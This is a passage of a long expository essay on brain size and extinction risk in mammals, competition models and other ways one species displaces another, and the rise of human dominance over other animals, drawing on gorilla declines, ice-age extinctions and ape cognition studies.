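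A large brain doesn't seem to give a species a large range, either. Among 174 living species of carnivore, those with larger brains relative to their body size tend to have smaller ranges, according to *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size in carnivorans*. Large brains therefore seem to help a small founding population survive in an unfamiliar place, but they don't reliably help a species get there or spread over a larger area.

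There is less evidence on whether large-brained lineages give rise to more species. In 2003, Nektaria Nicolakakis, Sol and Lefebvre found that groups of birds with more flexible behaviour contain more species, but they found no link between flexibility and extinction risk.

### Carnivores over 40 million years

The fossil record shows which species died out before humans had much influence. The ecologist Eric Abelson used it to study 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*. They ranged from a bear dog that died out more than 33 million years ago to wolves, which still exist. For each period, Abelson compared the species that survived with those that disappeared.

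A 2019 study of carnivores found that species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to go extinct in any given period. For an animal the size of a weasel, doubling brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction. In the largest-bodied tenth of species, it made little difference. The study is the best evidence that large brains help species survive over long periods, but it covers only one order of mammals. Carnivores hunt, and a large brain might be less useful to an animal that eats grass.

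### Survivors of the last ice age

Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, roughly half of the world's large land mammal species died out as modern humans spread and the climate changed. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) asked whether the survivors had larger brains. Because brains do not fossilise, they compared the braincase volumes of 291 living species with those of 50 that died out between 115,000 and 500 years ago. They left out species from small islands. They also left out mammals under 1.4 kg, because the smallest extinct species in their data weighed 11 kg.

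The size of the difference depended on how the team accounted for ancestry. With a single regression line for all species, living mammals had brains 83% larger than extinct mammals of the same body mass. The difference fell to 53% when the team allowed each order its own average brain size, and to 14% when they used the full family tree. So most of the 83% reflects which groups of mammals died out. The difference between survivors and their extinct close relatives was much smaller, but still statistically significant (p = 0.008 in the best-fitting model).

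The groups with the smallest brains lost all their giants. In South America, the lost giants included ground sloths weighing over four tonnes and glyptodonts, armoured relatives of armadillos that weighed more than a tonne. Australia lost *Diprotodon*, a one-tonne relative of wombats. The largest living member of *Diprotodon*'s order in the data is the red kangaroo, at about 45 kg.

Those two continents also suffered some of the worst extinctions, and their animals had no experience of human hunters. A ground sloth may have died out because it had a small brain, because it lived in South America, or for both reasons. Dembitzer and colleagues think that both mattered, but their models included no term for continent, so they could not separate the two. The fate of elephants and their relatives suggests that place mattered a great deal. They have large brains, but all those in the Americas died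 out, including mammoths, close relatives of the Asian elephant. The survivors live in Africa and Asia, where large mammals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer.

Even if these findings are correct, brain size added little to the explanation of which species died out. Body mass and ancestry explained about 81% of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

### Species in danger today

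Biologists usually measure a living species' risk of extinction with the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which grades species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". Abelson compared these grades with the relative brain sizes of several hundred mammals in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016). Species with larger relative brains were in more danger, especially among small-bodied species. He told Stanford University, in *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, that the cause was unclear. Large-brained animals might, for example, suffer more when food is scarce or face problems that thinking cannot solve, such as polluted water.

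According to Gizmodo, an earlier analysis by Abelson of 147 living North American mammals had suggested the opposite, that a large brain was an advantage for species under 10 kg. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* also reported that among small mammals such as rodents, big-brained species might fare better in the future. Abelson got opposite results from different sets of species, which suggests that the pattern in small mammals is not very robust.

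Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues criticised the 2016 study for ignoring traits associated with both brain size and extinction risk, such as slow reproduction. They used path analysis to account for such traits. In this method, a researcher first draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One diagram might have an arrow from brain size to weaning age and another from weaning age to extinction risk, but none directly from brain size to extinction risk. If this diagram is correct, then among species that wean at the same age, those with larger brains should be at no greater risk than those with smaller brains. The researcher checks predictions like this against the data and rejects diagrams whose predictions fail.

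The researcher then estimates the strength of each arrow in a surviving diagram. Suppose that species with brains one standard deviation larger wean their young half a standard deviation later, and that weaning one standard deviation later raises risk by 0.2 standard deviations. The indirect effect of brain size on risk is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. This result depends on the diagram being correct. The directions of the arrows are assumptions, and omitting an important trait can distort the other estimates.

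Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 36 causal diagrams. The best one linked brain size to extinction risk only indirectly, through slow reproduction, with no direct arrow between them. If intelligence had protected mammals in some other way, a direct arrow showing a benefit should have appeared. However, a separate check estimated the direct effect very imprecisely, at 0.41 (95% interval −1.07 to 2.11), where positive values mean greater risk. For comparison, the effect of weaning age was 0.51. The data therefore do not rule out a fairly large direct benefit or harm.

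The team also compared species by the threats they face. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, those with long gestation and late weaning tended to be at greater risk of extinction. Among the 40 species that suffer from habitat loss but not exploitation, no trait predicted risk, but only 11 of those species were threatened, which is too few to detect much. In primates, larger brains were associated with greater risk even after the team accounted for slow reproduction and sparse populations. The reason is unclear from this analysis. Hunters might prefer the larger-brained species, for instance, or those species might depend more on undisturbed forest.

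In August 2026, Bernard Asanbe reported a similar result for 314 species in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*. He used five traits to predict overall extinction risk and exposure to eight kinds of threat, such as farming, hunting and climate change. Brain mass was the most consistent predictor across these threats, and larger-brained species were at greater risk. A small range was the strongest predictor of overall extinction risk.

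This study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Asanbe counted a species as exposed to a threat if the Red List mentioned that threat at all, however mild. Biologists know more about monkeys and leopards than about shrews and bats, so they may have listed more threats for the better-known animals. The paper also contradicts itself on body mass, since it reports a negative effect under farming but describes this as greater danger for larger animals.

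### Separating the brain from the body

Put side by side, the studies of extinction give two opposite answers.

| Study | Species | Period | Larger brains went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abelson (2019) | 224 carnivores | 40 million to 12,000 years ago | Less extinction, except in the largest species |
| Dembitzer and colleagues | 341 mammals over 1.4 kg | 115,000 to 500 years ago | Less extinction |
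| Abelson (2016) | Several hundred mammals | Today | More danger, especially in small species |
| Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues | 474 mammals | Today | More danger, through slow reproduction |
| Asanbe | 314 Nigerian mammals | Today | More danger |

Part of the disagreement may come from the statistics. Heavier mammals nearly always have heavier brains, so a model has few cases that separate the effect of body mass from that of brain size. In Dembitzer's analysis, the estimated effect of body mass on extinction rose from 3.7 to 10.5 when the team added brain size, whose own effect was −10.7. These two effects are nearly equal and opposite, so the model is in effect predicting extinction from the ratio of brain to body. The mammals that died out could equally be described as having small brains for their bodies or large bodies for their brains.

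Those two descriptions suggest different causes. A glyptodont carried hundreds of kilograms of bony armour, which lowered its relative brain size but isn't evidence that it was less intelligent. Researchers also have to estimate an extinct animal's weight from its bones, and if they tend to overestimate it, extinct species will appear to have had smaller brains for their size than they did.

The relation between brain and body mass is curved, which creates a similar bias. Venditti and colleagues showed that a straight line overestimates the brain size of very large mammals. Dembitzer and colleagues used straight lines, and their extinct species included many of the largest animals, up to an 11-tonne elephant. Using the curve instead would probably narrow the gap in relative brain size between extinct and living species.

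Asanbe tried to avoid the problem by excluding combinations of traits that overlapped too much. His limit was a variance inflation factor of 2, which two traits exceed if one accounts for more than half of the variation in the other. Brain and body mass normally overlap far more than that, so it is unclear how both could be in the same model, as they seem to be. If a model included brain mass without body mass, the apparent effect of brain mass may largely be an effect of body size.

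### Slow breeders and fast threats

Abelson attributes the difference between his two studies to the arrival of humans, who he says "have completely changed the landscape of extinction". Before then, extinctions were rare and most changes were slow. A large-brained species that bred slowly still had time to adjust its behaviour and recover its numbers. Hunting and land clearance can kill animals faster than a slow-breeding species can replace them.

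Gorillas, for example, breed too slowly to withstand much hunting. If a third of a population are breeding females and each gives birth every four years, births add about 8% a year. Disease, accidents and old age cancel much of that, so hunters who kill more than a few percent of the animals each year will drive the population down. Susanne Shultz, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the 474-species study, told Inside Science that most of the study's threatened species face both exploitation and habitat loss (*Big Brains Help Humans, May Spell Bad News For Other Mammals*, 2016). She said that clever thinking cannot help small, scattered populations out of these "extinction traps".

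Birds offer a partial test of this explanation. In many species both parents feed the chicks, so a larger brain doesn't reduce the number of young the parents can raise. If large-brained mammals are endangered because they reproduce slowly, large-brained birds should be safer, and they seem to be. Among British birds, species with relatively large brains were less likely to decline. In a 2020 study, Simon Ducatez and colleagues collected more than 3,800 reports of new feeding behaviour and found that inventive species were at lower risk of extinction, mainly because they cope better with altered habitats.

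The explanation fits the ice-age extinctions less well. Humans probably helped cause many of them, so if human pressure makes large brains a burden, the survivors should have had smaller brains than the species that died out, but they had larger ones. Perhaps animals could learn to avoid people with spears, but not people with guns and bulldozers. The survivors' larger brains may instead be mostly due to where the small-brained giants lived and how researchers adjusted for body size, which is plausible because the remaining difference is only 14%.

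Differences in body size do not explain the conflicting results either. Abelson found that large brains benefited small carnivores in the ancient past, but that small mammals with large brains are in the most danger today. Dembitzer's team found a benefit in a sample that included many very large mammals, whereas Abelson found almost no benefit in the largest ancient carnivores.

Humans are a clear exception to the modern pattern. They have the largest relative brains of any primate but are in no danger of dying out from hunting or habitat loss. Manuela González-Suárez, who co-led the 474-species study, told Inside Science that human populations grow fast because people are good at living long and keeping their children alive. Mothers in societies without modern contraception also tend to have children closer together than other great apes do, partly because relatives help to feed the young.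 Through cooperation as well as intelligence, humans have therefore avoided much of the slow population growth that makes a large brain dangerous for a gorilla.

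## How one species displaces another

A slow-breeding species can survive for a very long time until another species starts to kill it or take what it needs. Displacement means that one population loses its range or niche to another, by any mechanism. People who say that the smarter species always wins often seem to be thinking of one mechanism, competitive exclusion, in which two species depend on the same limiting resources and one disappears because the other uses them better. Ecologists have modeled this with equations since the 1920s, and in those equations a better competitor can easily fail to eliminate a worse one.

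### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked independently, described competition with one equation for each species. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, write the equations in a form equivalent to this:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals of species 1 and species 2, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change. The intrinsic growth rates, r₁ and r₂, are each species' growth rate per individual when there is almost no competition. Each a is the fraction of a species' intrinsic growth rate that one competing individual takes away. The first subscript is the species harmed and the second is the species causing the harm, so a₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, and a₁₁ is the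 effect of one individual of species 1 on its own species. If species 1 lives alone, it stops growing at 1/a₁₁ individuals, when a₁₁N₁ equals 1.

Suppose two species of mouse eat the same seeds in a field. Either species could reach 1,000 individuals alone, so a₁₁ and a₂₂ are both 0.001. Species 1 is better at finding seeds, so it harms species 2 more (a₂₁ = 0.0012) than species 2 harms it (a₁₂ = 0.0008). To predict the outcome, ecologists ask whether a few individuals of one species can increase in a field full of the other. For a few mice of species 1 among 1,000 of species 2, the bracket in the first equation is about 1 − 0.0008 × 1,000, or 0.2, which is positive, so they increase. For a few mice of species 2 among 1,000 of species 1, the bracket in the second equation is about 1 − 0.0012 × 1,000, or −0.2, so they die out. Species 1 therefore takes over the field, even if it starts with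 only a few mice.

Now suppose that the two species eat partly different seeds, which halves the harm that each does to the other. The coefficient a₂₁ falls to 0.0006 and a₁₂ to 0.0004, so species 1 is still the better competitor by the same proportion. But each species now recovers whenever it becomes rare, because its bracket is then positive, at 0.6 for species 1 and 0.4 for species 2. The populations settle at about 789 and 526. The total is more than the field could support of either species alone, because the two species together eat more of the seeds.

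### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist G. F. Gause tested these ideas on single-celled organisms and published the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* summarises an experiment in which Gause grew three species of *Paramecium* in tubes containing bacteria and yeast. Each species reached a stable population when grown alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, because both fed mainly on floating bacteria. *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

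Ecologists turned this result into the competitive exclusion principle. In *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) derive a version in which the number of species that can stably coexist is at most the number of resources they compete for. With a single resource, at most one species can persist, because each species needs some minimum level of the resource to maintain its numbers, and the one with the lowest minimum keeps consuming it until too little is left for the others.

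Breeding fast does not guarantee success. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (1934) that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* in their experiments, but that *P. aurelia* was more resistant to the waste that builds up in a crowded tube. This is consistent with the equations, in which the growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how quickly the mice reach an outcome but not which species survives.

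### How much better a competitor has to be

The modern theory, due largely to the ecologist Peter Chesson, separates how much two species' needs overlap from how much better one of them competes. Both quantities come from the same four coefficients:

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₁a₂₂ / a₁₂a₁₁)

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the niche overlap, and κ₁/κ₂ is the competitive advantage of species 1 over species 2. Ecologists call the second quantity a fitness ratio, but it compares whole species and is different from the fitness of an individual. The species coexist if

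ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

So species 1 excludes species 2 only if its advantage is greater than 1/ρ. The two fields of mice give these values:

| | Same seeds | Partly different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Niche overlap (ρ) | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Advantage of species 1 (κ₁/κ₂) | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Advantage needed for exclusion (1/ρ) | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| Outcome | Species 2 dies out | Both survive |

When the mice eat the same seeds, a 2% advantage is enough for exclusion, but when their diets differ, species 1 would have to be about twice as good, so it doesn't exclude the other. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson calls anything that makes species more equal an equalizing mechanism, and anything that makes a species limit itself more than it limits its rivals a stabilizing mechanism. Only stabilizing mechanisms are essential to stable coexistence. Two equally good species with identical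 needs would drift in numbers until one disappeared by chance.

Real species are harder to analyse. Song and colleagues show that niche overlap and competitive advantage are almost always linked, so a change in diet that reduces one will usually alter the other. Which species competes better also depends on the conditions. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* uses Chesson's inequality to forecast the temperature at which one species of fruit fly would exclude another. If each species harms the other more than it harms itself, neither can increase from low numbers where the other is established, so a worse competitor can win by arriving first.

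For the past century, theories of competition have guided much of the research on how species interact, as Simha (2022) notes in a critique that also discusses the evidence against those theories' predictions. Researchers have applied models of competition to modern humans and Neanderthals. But one species can also displace another without competing with it.

### Predators, habitat, disease and interbreeding

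A predator can eliminate its prey without being the more intelligent species. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam in the 1940s, probably in military cargo. It wiped out the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, and eliminated or severely reduced many of the island's other birds. Snakes have much smaller brains for their size than birds do, but Guam's birds had evolved without a predator of this kind.

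A species can also destroy the habitat that others need. In southern Chile and Argentina, beavers from North America create ponds in forests whose trees did not evolve to survive flooding. The beavers have no use for the forests' other inhabitants.

Disease can cause much of a displacement that looks like the result of competition. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales. Greys compete with reds for food, but they also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms greys and usually kills reds. Red squirrels have disappeared many times faster where the virus is present.

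Finally, two populations can merge. Mallards introduced to New Zealand interbreed with the native grey duck. Few pure grey ducks remain, and the species is vanishing as a distinct population even though many of its genes survive in hybrids. This is an extreme case of introgression, the entry of genes from one population into another through interbreeding.

### What introduced species show

Introduced species also show how often each of these mechanisms leads to extinction. Most introduced species do no known damage. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, counts more than 37,000 established introduced species. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of them.

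Introduced species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16%. An earlier review, *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, lists them as a cause of only about a third of animal extinctions (261 of 782). Both assessments find that island species are especially vulnerable. Many evolved without mammalian predators and have nowhere else to go.

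Competition rarely seems to drive a species extinct. Davis (2003) concluded in *Biotic Globalization* that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss and interactions such as predation. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines then examined all the documented vertebrate extinctions that researchers had linked to introduced species and found that predators caused four-fifths of them, according to The New York Times (2008). The later *Scientists' warning* review also concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions.

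Competition can be a common source of harm to native species even if it rarely drives them extinct. In Roy and colleagues' figures, competition accounts for 24% of the documented harm to native species, predation for 18%, and changes to soil, water and other properties of an ecosystem for 27%. These percentages cover every kind of harm, including slower growth and smaller populations, so they don't measure how often each cause leads to extinction.

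Sax explained the difference to The New York Times: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." To displace its rival, a competitor has to be better by a wide enough margin everywhere the rival lives. A plant that loses on rich soil may survive on poor soil, whereas a goat will eat it on both. Competition may also be slower than predation, and invasions are recent, so some native species that seem to be coexisting with a newcomer today could eventually die out.

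Biologists cannot always tell which mechanism caused a displacement. On Mauritius, the native day geckos at some sites disappeared within about 12 years of the arrival of a larger species, the giant Madagascar day gecko. *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* describes the newcomers competing with native geckos by chasing them away from flowers and tree sap, but the newcomers may also have eaten them. The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, which has a simple network of nerves and no brain, is a clearer case of competition. It ate so much of the zooplankton in the Black Sea that it contributed to the collapse of the anchovy, which depends on the same food. It has not had this effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

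### Cats and dogs in North America

Fossils cover a long enough period to reveal slow competition. In 2015, Daniele Silvestro and colleagues studied the dog family, which evolved in North America about 40 million years ago. It had more than 30 species there at its peak, around 22 million years ago, but has only about nine today. Two of its three main branches died out, including the borophagines, some of which could crush bones. The third contains all living dogs, wolves and foxes.

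The team used the ages of fossils to estimate when each species arose and died out. They then tested whether extinctions in each branch became more frequent with changes in climate, changes in the dogs' body size, or increases in the number of rival carnivore species. The number of rival species had the strongest effect. As it rose, the two extinct branches lost species faster and produced fewer new ones. Some rivals were other dogs, and others were cats, whose ancestors had arrived from Asia. Cats may have contributed to the extinction of as many as 40 dog species, but the team found no sign that dogs harmed cats.

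This is good evidence that one group can displace another through competition, but it is still a correlation. If the spread of grassland helped cats and harmed some dogs, for instance, cats would have increased as those dogs declined even if the two had never competed for prey. Silvestro's team also didn't test intelligence, and suggests that cats were simply more efficient hunters. The process took millions of years, and cats never displaced the ancestors of wolves and coyotes.

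### Why light hunting can eliminate slow breeders

Humans have displaced animals by most of these routes, but they have displaced large mammals mainly by killing them. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* (Yusefi, Brito and colleagues, 2022) studied 156 mammal species and found that hunting and persecution best predicted a species' risk of extinction. Small litters added to the risk. Among the 117 small species, only human presence, land use and roads clearly mattered. The study had no counts of dead animals and based its hunting scores on the Red List's records of threats, which have the same weakness here as in Asanbe's Nigerian study. *Multiple causes of high extinction risk in large mammal species* (Cardillo, Mace and colleagues) found a similar division worldwide. Extinction risk increases sharply above a body mass of about 3 kg, where a species' own traits begin to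 matter as well as its environment.

Slow breeding makes a population more vulnerable to hunting. Suppose a population can grow by 3% a year without hunting, and hunters kill an extra 5% a year. It shrinks by 2% a year, so it halves in about 35 years (ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35) and falls to about an eighth of its original size in a century. A population that can grow by 30% a year would still grow by 25% under the same hunting.

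Hunting like this is light enough to escape notice. In a population of 10,000, hunters kill 500 animals in the first year while natural growth replaces 300, so the population shrinks by only 2%. If hunters instead go on killing 500 a year as the animals become rarer, the last ones die after about 31 years. Killing 5% a year would not even have halved the population by then.

A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually can't drive it extinct, because the predator starves when the prey becomes scarce. The Canada lynx, for example, declines soon after the snowshoe hare does, which gives the hares time to recover. People can keep killing a rare animal whenever they meet one, because they can live on fish, deer or grain instead.

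### People and climate in the ice-age extinctions

Biologists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether humans or climate caused the extinctions of large mammals during and after the last ice age. Most of the evidence now points to humans as the main cause worldwide, with climate contributing in some regions.

Timing is the main evidence that humans caused the extinctions of large animals. Australia lost most of its giant animals by about 40,000 years ago, after people arrived but long before the ice age ended. The Americas lost theirs mostly between about 15,000 and 11,000 years ago, and Madagascar within the past 2,000 years or so. Large mammals had survived many earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans, lost relatively few. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues concluded that these patterns fit the spread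 of humans much better than they fit changes in climate. The largest animals suffered most, as expected if slow breeding made them vulnerable. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more 50,000 years ago, only 11 survive. The survivors also had somewhat larger brains for their size, though it is unclear why.

North America is the most disputed case, because people arrived there around the time the climate was changing fast. In 2021, Mathew Stewart and colleagues compared radiocarbon dates for humans and large animals there, and found that the animals declined when temperatures fell, with no lasting relation to the number of people. But such dates are a crude measure of population, and a slow-breeding species could decline without a large increase in people if a few hunters are enough to eliminate it.

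Archaeologists have also found clear signs of hunting for only a handful of the more than 30 genera that North America lost. Mammoths are among them. In 2024, James Chatters and colleagues analysed the bones of a child who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago and was young enough to have been nursing. Chemical traces in the bones suggested that mammoth made up roughly 40% of the mother's diet.

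A small human population can be enough to wipe out other species, as happened with the moa of New Zealand. When Polynesian settlers arrived in the thirteenth century, they found nine species of these flightless birds, which took years to mature and the largest of which weighed over 200 kg. The settlers had no guns or metal tools, but they ate moa and their eggs and burned forest. All nine species were gone within about two centuries, without any major change in climate. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the country probably had no more than about 2,000 people when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island.

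### What happened to gorillas

There are two species of gorilla, western and eastern, each with two subspecies. Some of their rarity predates modern hunting. Genomes suggest that mountain gorillas, an eastern subspecies, declined over about the past 100,000 years, perhaps partly because forests shrank. But the main causes of the steep losses in recent decades are hunting, habitat loss and Ebola.

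The western lowland gorilla is by far the most numerous gorilla subspecies. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 360,000 remained in 2013, and that their numbers had been falling by 2.7% a year, fast enough to halve in about 25 years. Hunters kill gorillas for meat and use logging roads to get into forests that were once hard to reach. Gorillas were more common where guards patrolled, where people were far away and where Ebola had not struck.

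Ebola, a virus with seven genes, can kill gorillas much faster than hunters do. Between 2002 and 2004, it killed more than 90% of the gorillas that Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues were following at the Lossi sanctuary in the Republic of Congo, and they estimated about 5,000 deaths in the surrounding area. A gorilla population that loses 90% of its members and then grows 3% a year would need almost 80 years to recover.

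Grauer's gorilla, the other eastern subspecies, lives in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. An estimated 16,900 were alive in the mid-1990s, before civil war brought guns into the forest, along with miners who hunted for food. The estimate fell to 3,800 in 2016, though a later survey raised it to 6,800.

Mountain gorilla numbers have recovered. In the late 1960s, Rwanda turned about 40% of its gorilla park into farmland, largely to grow pyrethrum, a daisy that yields an insecticide. Poachers also killed gorillas, sometimes by accident in snares set for antelope. By 1981, only about 250 gorillas remained in the Virunga mountains, which Rwanda shares with Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Counts published in 2018 and 2019 found 604 there and 459 in the other population, centred on Bwindi in Uganda, for a total of 1,063. In 2018, the Red List moved mountain gorillas from "critically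 endangered" to "endangered".

In 2011, Martha Robbins and colleagues studied the recovery of gorillas in the Virungas by comparing two sets of groups between 1967 and 2008. Some groups were used to people, so rangers could guard them every day and vets could treat their injuries and illnesses. These groups grew by 4.1% a year. The other groups had only ordinary protection and shrank by 0.7% a year. Veterinary care might account for up to 40% of the difference.

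This comparison fits Bostrom's claim that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. Both sets of gorillas were equally intelligent and lived in the same mountains, and they differed mainly in what people did for them. Humans displaced gorillas in pursuit of meat, timber, minerals and farmland, not by being better at finding leaves and fruit. Gorillas bred too slowly to replace the animals that died as a result.

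Greater human intelligence was not enough by itself to cause the decline of gorillas. People 10,000 years ago were probably about as intelligent as people today, and they shared Africa with gorillas without driving them close to extinction. Since then, the human population has grown from a few million to eight billion, and people have acquired guns, logging roads and a world market for the resources in and under the forest.

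## How humans came to dominate other animals

Humans' power over other species has several possible sources. Individual people may be better than other animals at solving problems. People also inherit knowledge from earlier generations, cooperate in large groups and are extremely numerous. Humans today have all these advantages, which makes it hard to tell which matter most, but they did not acquire them all at the same time.

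### Brain growth and population growth

Hominins are all species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. From about 3.5 to 2 million years ago, their brains stayed at around 450 cubic centimetres, about 20% larger than a chimpanzee's. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analysed nearly 1,000 skulls and found that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, instead found that growth stopped between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago, then resumed.

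Human brains reached their modern size long before farming began. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Homo sapiens* skulls from between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago average 1,458 cc and show no trend. Few of these skulls come from the early part of that period. The human population, by contrast, grew enormous only recently, though estimates for early dates are very rough.

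| Date | Development | People alive |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* skulls | Unknown, probably under a million |
| 50,000 years ago | Modern humans spread through Asia and into Australia | Unknown, probably a few million at most |
| 12,000 years ago | First farming | 1–10 million |
| 5,000 years ago | Early cities and writing | 15–45 million |
| 2,000 years ago | Roman and Han Chinese empires | 200–300 million |
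| 1800 | Early industry | About 1 billion |
| Today | | About 8 billion |

If four million people were alive when farming began, the population has since doubled about 11 times, while brains have not grown at all.

The writer David Chapman uses this delay to argue against the idea that intelligence by itself brings power. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and attributes their later power to cultural evolution (quoted by a commenter in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*). He overstates the delay if he means it lasted until farming. Hunter-gatherers crossed the sea to Australia and probably helped wipe out its giant animals tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Even so, about 250,000 years separate the oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls from the first continent-wide effects of this kind.

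Climate may explain part of the delay. The last ice age was cold and dry, with sudden swings in temperature, and people in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of its end. But an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, lasted more than 10,000 years, and archaeologists have found no sign of farming from it. So people's minds, knowledge or numbers probably changed in between.

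### Have human brains shrunk?

DeSilva's team reported in 2021 that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, and that they shrank about 50 times faster than they had earlier grown. The team suggested that people no longer needed such large brains once they could rely on writing and on what others knew. It compared people to ants, whose colonies make decisions that no single ant could make.

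In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of the skulls came from the past century or so, while only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the skulls by century and looked only at *Homo sapiens*, they found no change in 300,000 years.

DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds of skulls from a well-sampled century. They revised their data and compared the older skulls with several separate collections of modern measurements. The modern averages were 100 to 150 cc lower than those of the older skulls.

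The physicist Liberato De Caro (2024), in a commentary on *Human brains have shrunk*, pointed out another problem with the data, which included 25 skulls from Algeria that were about 11,500 years old. He estimated that 20 of them were male. Men have larger brains on average, so these skulls made the later decline look more sudden. Without them, he found a slow decline that may have lasted for the whole history of the species. But the age of a skull explained only about 5% of the variation in brain volume.

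Human brains have probably shrunk somewhat, since several modern collections give similar averages, but the timing is unclear, and having too many male fossils in the sample could exaggerate the decline. Bodies have also become smaller, though not by enough to explain a drop in brain volume of 100 cc or more. Even if brains did shrink, that wouldn't show that people became less intelligent, because brain volume is only weakly related to test scores among humans. But it would make it even harder to attribute the growth of human power over the past 12,000 years to larger brains.

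### Comparing small children with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared human minds with those of other apes by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

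| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

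Children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on tasks about the physical world, but children were far better at learning by watching. If humans just had more general intelligence, children should have led by a similar amount on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which give children access to what their group already knows.

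The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which would hide some differences in physical skill. The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann's team therefore allowed that the special human ability might be a broader ability to reason about invisible causes, including other people's intentions.

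A human experimenter ran all the tests, which might have favoured the children. But the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species.

The participants' ages limit what the experiment can show about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains still had years to develop. An adult human would easily beat a chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks, but adults have had decades of instruction from other people, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage comes from a better brain.

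### Lost explorers

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. A kayak, for instance, combines many small improvements, and its builder does not need to know who made them or why they work.

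Henrich supports this with stories of European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it in a way that reduced the danger. The explorers ate large amounts of it without preparing it properly and grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

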